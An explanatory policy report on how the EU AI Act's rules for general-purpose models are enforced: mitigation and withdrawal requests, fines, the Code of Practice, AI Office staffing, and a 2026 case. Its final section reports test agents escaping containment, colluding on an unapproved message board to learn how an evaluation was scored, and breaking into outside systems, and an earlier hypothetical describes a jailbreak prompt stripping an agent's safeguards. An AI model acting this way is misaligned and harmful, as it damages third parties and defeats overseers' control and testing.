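In the earlier example, the AI Office doubts a company's tests of its model for biological weapons risks. Suppose that the model is already on sale. The company and the AI Office discuss the scoring informally for six weeks. The Commission then sends an information request with a four-week deadline, and the company replies with summaries instead of transcripts. The Commission spends three weeks consulting the AI Board, then gives the company two weeks to provide access to the model. Testing takes four weeks, and analysing the results takes another two.

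After 21 weeks, the AI Office has found that novices get substantial help if they rephrase their questions. This could well amount to a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission tells the company that it intends to request mitigation and gives it ten working days to comment. The company offers a new filter instead, and after four weeks of negotiation the Commission makes the offer binding. By then, nearly six months have passed, and the model has been on sale throughout.

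The law fixes none of these periods except the ten working days. The AI Office could have saved ten weeks by skipping the informal talks and the information request, because this is a systemic-risk model and the doubt concerns a systemic risk. It would still have needed the evaluation to request mitigation under clause (b). At the same pace, Board consultation, access, testing, analysis and comments would still have taken 13 weeks.

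By the end of the process, the company may have replaced the model with a more capable one. Commitments that cover only the old model would then achieve little, so the Commission should insist that they also cover successor models.

### An urgent case

Suppose researchers publish a short prompt that removes all the safeguards from a coding agent that runs on its developer's servers. Within a day, criminals use the agent to shut down hospital computers in two EU countries.

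Under clause (c), the Commission could immediately ask the developer to suspend the agent in the EU, without a prior information request, evaluation or incident report. Because the case was urgent, it could hear the developer afterwards. It could instead order an interim measure, but only if the developer appeared to have broken the Act, for example by ignoring earlier warnings about the prompt. If the weakness was new and the developer had tested its model properly, there might be no infringement to justify such a measure.

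Clause (c) therefore seems the better tool even in an emergency. It covers more situations, its legal basis is secure, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses to comply. The main advantage of an interim measure is that it is formally an order, which might matter if a developer argued that a request under clause (c) was not binding.

If the developer had released the agent's weights for download, either measure would stop it from distributing new copies, but the criminals could keep using the copies they had. The Commission would have to rely on hospitals' defences and the police.

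### The way back down

A case can end without a fine in two ways. The Commission can accept binding commitments and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Or, if it has opened proceedings for a fine and finds no grounds to impose one, it must close them by a formal decision under Article 6 of the procedural regulation. The Commission may close proceedings because it is satisfied with what the company has since changed, so closure does not necessarily mean that the company did nothing wrong.

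The European Commission can reopen closed proceedings, in particular if:

- the measures it requested have proved ineffective;
- the provider has not respected its binding commitments;
- the decision to close relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information;
- the systemic risks of the model have changed significantly.

The list is not exhaustive. CCIA Europe had objected that open-ended reopening would leave companies permanently uncertain, and asked the Commission to reopen cases only on significant new evidence relevant to the original case. That limit would suit competition law better than AI, because a company can make a model much more dangerous after a case closes, for instance by connecting it to new tools, even if no new evidence emerges about the original case. The Commission could still have made the list exhaustive, since these four grounds already cover most good reasons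 to reopen a case.

The rules for lifting a restriction are much less developed. Neither Article 93 nor the procedural regulation specifies what a provider must show before it can put a withdrawn model back on the market, who checks the repair, or how quickly the Commission must decide. Perez found that none of the other binding rules on stopping AI fully specifies when operation may resume. A provider that receives a request to withdraw a model would do well to ask, within its ten working days, for a written test that the repaired model has to pass.

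## How fines are set

Unlike a request for mitigation or withdrawal, which concerns what a provider does next, a fine penalises something it has already done. The maximum fine depends on the size of the company, not on how serious the breach was. The European Commission does not appear to have published a method for choosing an amount below the maximum.

### One ceiling for four grounds

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps a fine at 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling covers all four grounds for a fine:

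- the provider infringed "the relevant provisions" of the Act;
- it failed to answer a request for documents or information, or its answer was incorrect, incomplete or misleading;
- it failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, such as mitigation or withdrawal;
- it did not give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The broadest ground for a fine is infringing "the relevant provisions" of the Act. Koivula and Koch consider it highly plausible that these include procedural duties as well as the substantive ones in Articles 53 and 55. On their reading, the Commission could also fine a company for failing to notify it of a model above the compute threshold, or for not appointing a representative in the EU.

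The other grounds let the Commission fine a company without proving that its model broke any rule. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out that refusing an information request is enough for a fine. Suppose the AI Office asks a company for transcripts of a test for biological weapons risks, and the company withholds them. The Commission could fine it up to the full 3 per cent, even if the transcripts would have shown the model was safe.

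Lawfare gives a lower ceiling, 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million, for failures to provide information or access. Article 101 contains no such ceiling, and the figures probably come from Article 99, which covers other breaches of the Act. A single ceiling makes sense because, if the fine for withholding evidence were capped at 1 per cent, a company could save money by hiding a serious breach.

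Article 101 does not specify whether the ceiling applies to each breach or to a whole case. If a company released a model without assessing its risks and then misled the Commission about it, the Commission might be able to fine it up to 3 per cent for each breach, or only up to 3 per cent in total.

### What the ceiling means for different companies

The maximum fine is €15 million for turnover up to €500 million, the level at which 3 per cent of turnover equals €15 million. If turnover is higher, the maximum is 3 per cent of it.

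| Worldwide annual turnover | 3 per cent of turnover | Ceiling | Ceiling as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €300,000 | €15 million | 150% |
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

Relative to turnover, the ceiling is therefore much higher for small companies. Article 99 avoids this for small and medium-sized enterprises by capping their fines at the lower of the two amounts. The July 2026 Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extended most of this relief to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the medium-sized category, but left Article 101 unchanged. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could face a fine of up to €3 million for breaking the rules on high-risk systems, but up to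 €15 million for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. The principle of proportionality should prevent a ruinous fine for late paperwork, but Article 101 has no lower cap for small developers.

The maximum fine for a fast-growing company could depend heavily on when the Commission makes its decision. "The preceding financial year" presumably means the year before the Commission imposes the fine. If a company's turnover grew from €4 billion in 2026 to €12 billion in 2027, the maximum fine would be €120 million for a decision in 2027 and €360 million for one in 2028.

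Lawfare estimates that 3 per cent of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. This assumes that the whole group's turnover counts, although Article 101 mentions only the provider's. If a subsidiary with a turnover of €2 billion provides the model and its group has a turnover of €100 billion, the ceiling would be €60 million based on the subsidiary's turnover or €3 billion based on the group's. The Commission will probably argue for using the group's turnover, as it does in competition cases.

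### How Article 99 grades other breaches

For most other breaches of the Act, Article 99 sets three ceilings, according to the type of breach. The text is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. In each case the higher amount applies, except to smaller companies:

- prohibited AI practices: €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover;
- most other duties, including those for high-risk systems: €15 million or 3 per cent;
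- incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given to authorities: €7.5 million or 1 per cent.

Article 101 has no equivalent grading. It sets the same maximum fine for a company that publishes its training summary late and for one that releases a model knowing its risks are unacceptable.

A model developer can still face the 7 per cent ceiling for its products. For example, the Act bans apps designed to generate nude images of real people without their consent from 2 December 2026, and any fine for selling one would fall under Article 99. The ceiling for the developer's models is lower than under other EU technology laws. Lawfare compares it with 6 per cent under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and 4 per cent under the General Data Protection Regulation.

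### What lowers a fine

The Commission can impose a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The Act defines neither word, but negligence normally means the provider should have known better. A provider that sent the wrong test results because nobody checked the file would probably be negligent. The provider would have a better defence if the error came from a fault in another company's software that no reasonable check would have found.

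Once the Commission has established fault, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The fine must be proportionate, but it must also be "effective" and "dissuasive", which favours a larger amount.

Article 99 gives authorities a much longer list of factors, including whether the company reported the problem itself, how far it cooperated, what it did to limit the harm, and whether it profited from the breach. Article 101 mentions none of these. The Commission could still consider them under gravity or proportionality, and it would be unwise to ignore them. A developer would have more reason to report an unclear incident if the law expressly promised a lower fine for doing so.

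Article 101 requires the Commission to take account of binding commitments under Article 93(3) and of commitments made in a code of practice, but it does not specify whether they should raise or lower the fine. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) wrote that it may treat commitments "implemented in line with" an approved code as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances. A company that signs the Code and ignores it should therefore not expect a lower fine. Signing could even count against the company, because it would struggle to claim that it did not know what good practice required.

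The guidelines also provide some leniency on testing. When enforcing the rules, the Commission plans to consider that outside evaluators are still developing their methods and may be inconsistent at first.

Fines under other laws may also affect the size of a fine. Under a recital in the Omnibus on AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines, the authorities should consider any final penalty that the same provider has already received for the same conduct, so that the total stays proportionate.

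### No published method

None of this shows how large a fine a company is likely to face for a given breach. Neither the guidelines nor the procedural regulation explains how the Commission will turn gravity and duration into an amount. In competition law, by contrast, the Commission's 2006 guidelines start from a share of the affected sales and multiply it by the number of years the infringement lasted.

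Suppose two providers each have a turnover of €20 billion. One publishes its training summary two months late, and the other spends a year ignoring a request to withdraw a dangerous model. The second should clearly pay more, but the maximum fine for each is €600 million, and nothing published indicates whether the first should expect to pay €1 million or €50 million.

The Commission has some reason to wait, since it has no cases to learn from yet. An exact tariff would also let a company work out in advance whether a breach was worth the fine. Broad bands would largely avoid this problem. For example, the Commission could state what share of the maximum fine it would normally start from for each of three breaches: submitting documents late, failing to assess risks and defying a withdrawal request. Outsiders could then check how it graded fines.

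### Daily penalties

Article 101 refers to fixing the amount of "the fine or periodic penalty payment", although the rest of the article deals only with fines. A periodic penalty payment is a sum a company owes for each day it fails to comply. The procedural regulation repeats the term in its rules on time limits. Neither text specifies when the Commission may impose such a payment or how high it may be.

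Article 76 of the Digital Services Act lets the Commission charge a platform up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to supply information, submit to an inspection or obey interim measures, among other things. The Omnibus added a new Article 75c that gives the AI Office a similar power over the AI systems it supervises, but not over models.

This makes it hard to argue that the Commission already has the power under Article 101. EU law generally requires a clear legal basis for a penalty, and here the rate, the trigger and the purpose are all missing. The words look like a leftover from drafting. There seems to be little legal commentary on the question, and neither Koivula and Koch nor Lawfare mentions daily payments in their overviews of the Commission's powers.

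The gap would matter most if a company refused to cooperate. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, 5 per cent of average daily turnover is about €2.7 million. Daily payments at that rate would pass the €600 million ceiling after 219 days and keep growing. Under Article 101, a provider that had paid a fine for refusing access to its model would owe nothing more for each further day of refusal. The Commission could presumably make a new request and fine the provider again, but it would have to repeat the whole procedure.

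The AI Office could demand daily payments if OpenAI withheld information about ChatGPT, but the Commission could impose only a fine if the company withheld information about the underlying model. This would be odd, since OpenAI provides both. Article 75c also expressly allows fines for breaking binding commitments on AI systems, while Article 101 has no such express provision for models.

### From opening to decision

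The Commission starts by opening proceedings, as it reportedly plans to do against OpenAI and Anthropic. Before fining a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings.

Under the European Commission's procedural regulation, the provider can ask to see the file only at that point. The provider itself receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the other documents unredacted. The provider has to name these advisers in advance, and they cannot be its employees or pass on what they read. If a rival had supplied evidence about a model's weaknesses, for instance, the engineers who built the model might see only a redacted version, and the provider would depend on the outside experts to check the rest.

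The right of access does not cover the internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel, so even the advisers cannot see them. A provider whose case began with a qualified alert might never learn how the panel's members reached their view, though the Commission can disclose whatever it needs to prove the infringement.

The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, and the Commission need not consider anything that arrives late. The reply can run to 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, or roughly 40,000 words. Evidence in annexes does not count towards the limit. The deadline could be tight, because the outside advisers have to read the file in the same period, but the provider can ask for more time. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing.

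The Commission then either imposes a fine or closes the proceedings, and the regulation sets no deadline for this decision. The first cases could take a long time. According to Lawfare, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining powers under the Digital Services Act, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

The public may not learn the details of a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to inform the AI Board "as appropriate", but neither the article nor the procedural regulation requires the Commission to publish the decision. For AI systems, by contrast, the Omnibus requires the AI Office to publish the parties' names and any penalties.

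A provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union. EU courts can usually only uphold or annul a decision, but in these cases the Court has "unlimited jurisdiction", so it can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Without a published method for setting fines, the first judgments may do more than any guidance to establish how large the fine for a serious breach should be.

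### Time limits

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* shows that the Act's drafters wanted "appropriate limitation periods" for fines. The procedural regulation gives the Commission five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues or recurs, the five years start when it stops.

The five-year period restarts with any step in the Commission's investigation, including an information request, a request for access to a model or an invitation to a structured dialogue. The total limit is ten years, plus any time the Commission's decision is before the Court.

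Suppose a provider keeps inadequate safeguards on a model until March 2027. The Commission would normally have until March 2032 to fine the provider. If the Commission sends an information request in February 2030, the deadline moves to February 2035. If it then opens proceedings in June 2034, another five years would run to June 2039, but the outer limit ends the period in March 2037.

The Commission also indicated in its 2025 guidelines that it would use fines from 2 August 2026 against providers "not fully compliant on that date". This suggests it will focus on breaches that continued after it gained its powers, rather than on those that providers had already corrected.

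Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it. Each attempt to enforce payment restarts this period, and the period pauses while the provider has permission to pay later.

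## The first year, without enforcement powers

In the year before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, the AI Office depended on companies' cooperation, which it sought mainly through the Code of Practice.

### Who signed the Code

The Commission published the first list of signatories of the EU code of practice on 1 August 2025. The list included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, but Meta had declined to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

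The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* currently lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Google signed but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

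xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it accepted that the Code promotes AI safety but called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules "clearly over-reach". xAI has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. On systemic risk, it has made the same commitments as OpenAI or Google.

Meta did not sign any part of the Code. It had called the Code too restrictive and said it set Europe "down the wrong path", according to TechInformed. Meta still has to obey the Act, and the European Commission expects companies that don't sign to explain how they comply, for instance with a gap analysis that compares their measures with the Code's. Meta may therefore still be measured against the Code. The Commission also warned that such companies may receive more requests for information and for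 access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about them.

The list of signatories has become shorter since 2025. An earlier version of the European Commission's page listed 28 full signatories. Eight small organisations, including Lawise and Virtuo Turing, are no longer listed, and one company, AI Studio Delta, has joined. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but the Commission does not appear to have explained these changes. The departures make little difference to systemic risk, because none of the eight was a leading developer.

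No Chinese company was on the list in August 2025, and none is now. The absence of developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba probably leaves a bigger gap than Meta's, because the AI Office has had years of contact with Meta's lobbyists and lawyers in Brussels and much less with Chinese developers.

### What the AI Office promised signatories

The AI Office offered signatories a lenient first year. In the answers on its guidelines, the European Commission said the office would work closely with signatories so that they could release models in the EU without delay. If a signatory did not implement every commitment immediately, the office would assume good faith and would not consider the commitments broken. The Commission was more cautious in its separate answers on the Code, where it said only that the office would "not necessarily" see a breach. It gave cybersecurity measures as an example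 of something that takes time to put in place.

The Commission could not fine anyone that year, so the promise was mainly useful for later, when signatories could cite it if the Commission tried to penalise them for something from the first year. It also gave them less reason to comply quickly. The promise expired on 2 August 2026, the date from which the Commission had said it would enforce full compliance.

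Signatories also formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently.

### Staff and preparation

When the Code came out, the experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter recommended 100 staff for the AI Safety unit and 200 for everyone implementing the Act, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's website. The AI Office has grown since then, but it is still far from either figure:

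| When | Whole AI Office | Relevant teams |
|---|---|---|
| About half a year before the duties applied | About 85 | About 30 implementing the AI Act |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Safety unit still without a head |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 in the safety unit |
| Late July 2026 | No figure | 71 in the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together |

The first row comes from Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, and the second from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen gave the June figures in a reply to a member of the Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The last row is from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Press reports in July put the evaluation team at 36, slightly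 below Virkkunen's figure, perhaps because the two counts included different categories of staff.

The 38 extra people that McNeil reported at the end of July were probably not yet in place. According to Politis, the Commission had advertised contract posts that seem to be the same jobs, and about 40 were expected to become available across the two units during 2027. If the Commission fills them all and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people, a little over half of the 200 that the chairs wanted.

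Transformer attributes the slow growth to low pay, slow hiring and a citizenship requirement. Job postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Recruits must also be EU citizens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models but does not enforce any law, hires people of nearly all nationalities for many technical posts. It had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, and at least two people left the AI Office to join it that year.

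The AI Office tried to make up for its small size by using the scientific panel and outside contractors. The European Commission says one lot of its tender for technical assistance is for evaluating AI agents.

With so few people, the office's choice of priorities matters a great deal. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported that the office was expected to begin with problems widespread among all providers, such as safety and security. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said that enforcement should not be "headline-driven" and should also cover risks to fundamental rights (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). This is a fair concern, because discrimination by a model rarely makes news the way hacking and loss of control do. But the AI Office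 is the only regulator with a dedicated law for hacking and loss of control, while equality and data protection authorities already handle much of the rest.

The Commission also had to write the procedural regulation. By early December 2025 it was drafting a single legal act, which national officials were to discuss on 15 December, according to *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers it governs. The delay probably didn't hold up enforcement, since the Commission didn't send its first information requests until two weeks later, but it left providers almost no time to study the final rules.

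### The talks over Claude Mythos

The AI Office worked that year mainly through informal technical compliance dialogues. It held regular technical meetings with Anthropic under the Code from August 2025, according to ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic's Mythos*.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. Instead of selling it widely, Anthropic gave it to selected organisations, most of them American, so that they could repair their systems first. This scheme, called Project Glasswing, largely left out European banks and governments.

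The Commission wanted to know what Mythos could do, what it meant for the EU's cybersecurity and how Anthropic planned to run Glasswing. It could not demand answers before August, and it was debatable whether the Act covered a model that was not on general sale in the EU. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier therefore relied on the Code, telling reporters that signatories must assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. His reading fits the Code, which also covers models that a signatory is still developing or uses only internally.

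On 6 May the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, confirmed to a European Parliament committee that Anthropic had supplied some information but no access, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic had declined to attend, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Sioli pointed the committee to the powers the Commission would have from 2 August, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

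Five days later, Regnier said there had been "four or five meetings" with Anthropic, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026). OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the EU its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

At the end of May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to learn more about Mythos and ask Anthropic to make it available in the EU, according to The Star's *EU girds for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model* (2026). That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission it would let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The Commission publicly confirmed only "several productive meetings", according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* (2026).

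According to Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure. The US then issued an order on 12 June against foreign access to Mythos 5, which had become the current version. On 1 July, the Commission said that Anthropic's offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

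ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, about five months after the announcement and more than three months after the offer. The agency may use the model only for defence and did not receive the newer version, 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. ENISA had access to OpenAI's Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

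The Next Web seems too generous in calling this one of the first clear examples of the system the AI Act was designed to create. ENISA helps protect Europe's networks and does not judge whether Anthropic meets its duties under Article 55, and the Commission has announced no decision under Article 92 requiring Anthropic to give the AI Office access to Mythos. Regnier credited "constructive collaboration". The prospect of formal powers may have helped, but the Commission has not said so.

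The missing powers explain only part of the delay. The UK's AISI, which has no powers over AI companies, was one of the first bodies outside the US to test the original Mythos. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that the AI Office was "an unknown quantity" while AISI had a proven track record. The US government also opposed wider access on security grounds. A legal power to demand a model would not have removed either obstacle, although it would have given Anthropic a strong reason to settle the terms faster.

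### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI Omnibus, also called the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the Commission's enforcement powers began. It changed very little for general-purpose models. It did not change the compute threshold, the duties in Articles 53 and 55, the deadlines, the steps the Commission can take or the maximum fines.

The AI Office gained a good deal of work. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) noted in March that the office already had sole authority over the rules for models, and described the proposed Omnibus as "further centralisation". The final law made the office the only supervisor of AI systems integrated into very large online platforms and search engines, as well as systems that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT, according to The National Law Review. If a bank built its own customer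 service assistant on an OpenAI model, a national authority would normally supervise the assistant, and the AI Office would supervise only the model.

There is a good case for this division because a model's risks depend partly on the tools and safeguards around it, and one regulator can now examine both when the same company provides both. The office also received some powers over these systems that it lacks over models, such as imposing daily penalty payments. But when it took on the extra products, its two main units had 71 people and most of the new posts were still a year away.

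### What outsiders could know about compliance

At the end of the first year, the European Commission reported that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code and were implementing it, and that the AI Office had received information from them and held dialogues to improve their practices. The Commission does not appear to have published how many systemic-risk models companies had notified it of, how many Model Reports it had received, or what any dialogue had changed.

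An AI Office official gave a less favourable account in March 2026. The official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had been hesitant to share information, including through the mandatory summary of training data (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Both accounts could be true, since a company can sign the Code, attend meetings and still hold back documents.

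Publishing a training summary is one of the few duties that outsiders can check, because the summary has to be public. But a missing summary does not prove a breach, because companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. Anyone checking must first establish when the company released the model in the EU, and whether a later version counts as a new model.

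## The first use of the powers

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, days after OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. The break-ins led to the first enforcement case under the rules for general-purpose models. By early December the Commission had sent both companies questions and received their answers, but it had not announced an evaluation, a request for measures or a fine.

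### The break-ins

By 22 July OpenAI had disclosed that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been finding out how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than stealing the answers.

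Anthropic made its own disclosure at the end of July, and by 9 September it had reported four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

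The word "escaped" fits OpenAI's agents better than Anthropic's, which were already connected to the internet by mistake, though news reports often use it for both companies' models.

More cases became public in September. Researchers published details of a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used DseWiki, a wiki from Graz, Austria, as a message board. According to Soares, Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test.

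The legal dispute depends partly on whether any of these models were already on the EU market, and only some of the facts are public. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's authority argue that the incidents came before the models' release. But one of Anthropic's four incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, which already had customers when the US government restricted it on 12 June, so it was on sale somewhere before Anthropic disclosed any of the incidents. It is less clear whether any of those customers were in the EU, or whether the test took place before the release. In September, the Commission declined to comment on which model versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen.

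### The August requests

The Commission was already in talks with both companies about the incidents when the powers took effect, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. OpenAI had also notified the EU under the AI Act of the Hugging Face break-in, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It is less clear when Anthropic first told the Commission, or whether either company told it before telling the public.

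The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August. Two days later, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission was asking about three aspects of safety and security:

- how companies protect their models and the physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
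- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

These questions follow the general duties of systemic-risk providers and would have made sense even without the break-ins. A second set of questions, unrelated to hacking, went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

Reports differ on how many companies received the safety questions. Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions alone, while other outlets gave the same figure for all the requests together. The number that had to answer safety questions is therefore probably smaller, and the Commission does not seem to have published it.

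Virkkunen did not name any recipients either. She confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models, but said that the Commission had not written to every provider because it already had a very close dialogue with some. Agence Europe, citing Cornelißen, reported that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic were both in close contact with the office, so they may have avoided a formal request in August even though their agents had caused the incidents that made the news.

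The incidents were only part of the reason for the requests, although Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) presented the requests as a response to them. The incidents made security more urgent, but the Commission had also just gained the power to ask and had been waiting for some of the copyright information for months.

### The warnings in September

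On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about DseWiki. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because the Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the incident weeks before the company confirmed it publicly on 5 September. Regnier said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take.

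He was blunter on 11 September, the day the RubyGems research appeared. Asked about OpenAI's agents, he said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He then listed the Commission's powers, up to recalling a model. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

The warning had no legal effect, and Regnier did not say what would lead the Commission to restrict a model. It may still have influenced the companies, because developers who hear a spokesman mention a recall have a reason to answer the next set of questions carefully.

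Some in the industry wanted to go further than the EU. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development to let safety research catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would bring the leading laboratories together to discuss it. But according to Soares, when a journalist asked whether the proposal called for new rules, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

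### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 9 October the Commission named the two companies for the first time. Virkkunen said in an interview that it had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the cyberattacks, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that day. According to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, but she did not name them.

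Virkkunen also suggested that some of the companies' warnings about their own technology could be marketing, but added that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

On the same day, she told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the requests covered, among other subjects, whether the companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. In August she had described the security questions mainly in terms of theft.

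Euronews reported on 14 October that the requests were made because the AI Office had judged the documents both companies provided voluntarily to be insufficient. People familiar with the matter later told Bloomberg that the Commission wanted more detail about the break-ins and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU.

The published dates for these requests differ. Some reports suggest that the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in August but named them only in October. Inside IT presents the interview as supplying names that the Commission had withheld when it confirmed its requests to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen's descriptions of the requests in August and October also cover much the same topics. Stanciuc, however, dates the requests to October.

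The Commission most likely sent its requests in two rounds. Virkkunen's remark about close dialogue suggests that it left some leading developers out in August. The AI Office would also have needed time to read the voluntary documents before finding them insufficient, and the questions about the break-ins were more specific than the general ones on security. If there were two rounds, the second went out after the August requests and no later than 9 October. Only the Commission could confirm this, for instance by publishing the dates of its requests.

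The office can evaluate the models to check compliance if it finds the companies' replies to its formal requests insufficient. Its finding that the voluntary documents were insufficient is not enough by itself, because the companies did not provide them in response to a formal request.

The companies faced similar questions in the United States. On the day of the Euronews report, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, sent both companies legal demands for documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

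### The reported plan for formal proceedings

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its sources said the investigations could begin in December but might not start until January.

According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's questions. Reports of the plan therefore rely on anonymous sources, and the Commission could still drop the plan if the replies are good enough.

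Proceedings of this kind can end in a fine, but opening them would not mean that the Commission had found a breach. The Commission can order interim measures only before proceedings begin, so if it thinks it might urgently need to ban a model connected with these incidents, it has a reason to decide that first. It could still request a restriction under Article 93 after opening proceedings.

### What set each step in motion

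| Date in 2026 | Step | How firmly established | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 3 August | Talks with OpenAI and Anthropic | Reported by Reuters; the Commission later confirmed close contact | The companies' disclosures |
| 24 August | First requests to several providers | Confirmed | New powers, missing information and perhaps the incidents |
| 11 September | Public warning that mentions recall | Confirmed | A journalist's question about OpenAI's agents |
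| By 9 October | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | Confirmed, except for the exact date | Voluntary documents that the AI Office reportedly found insufficient |
| Early December | Assessment of the replies | Confirmed | The companies had answered |
| December or January | Formal proceedings | Reported plan | Not public |

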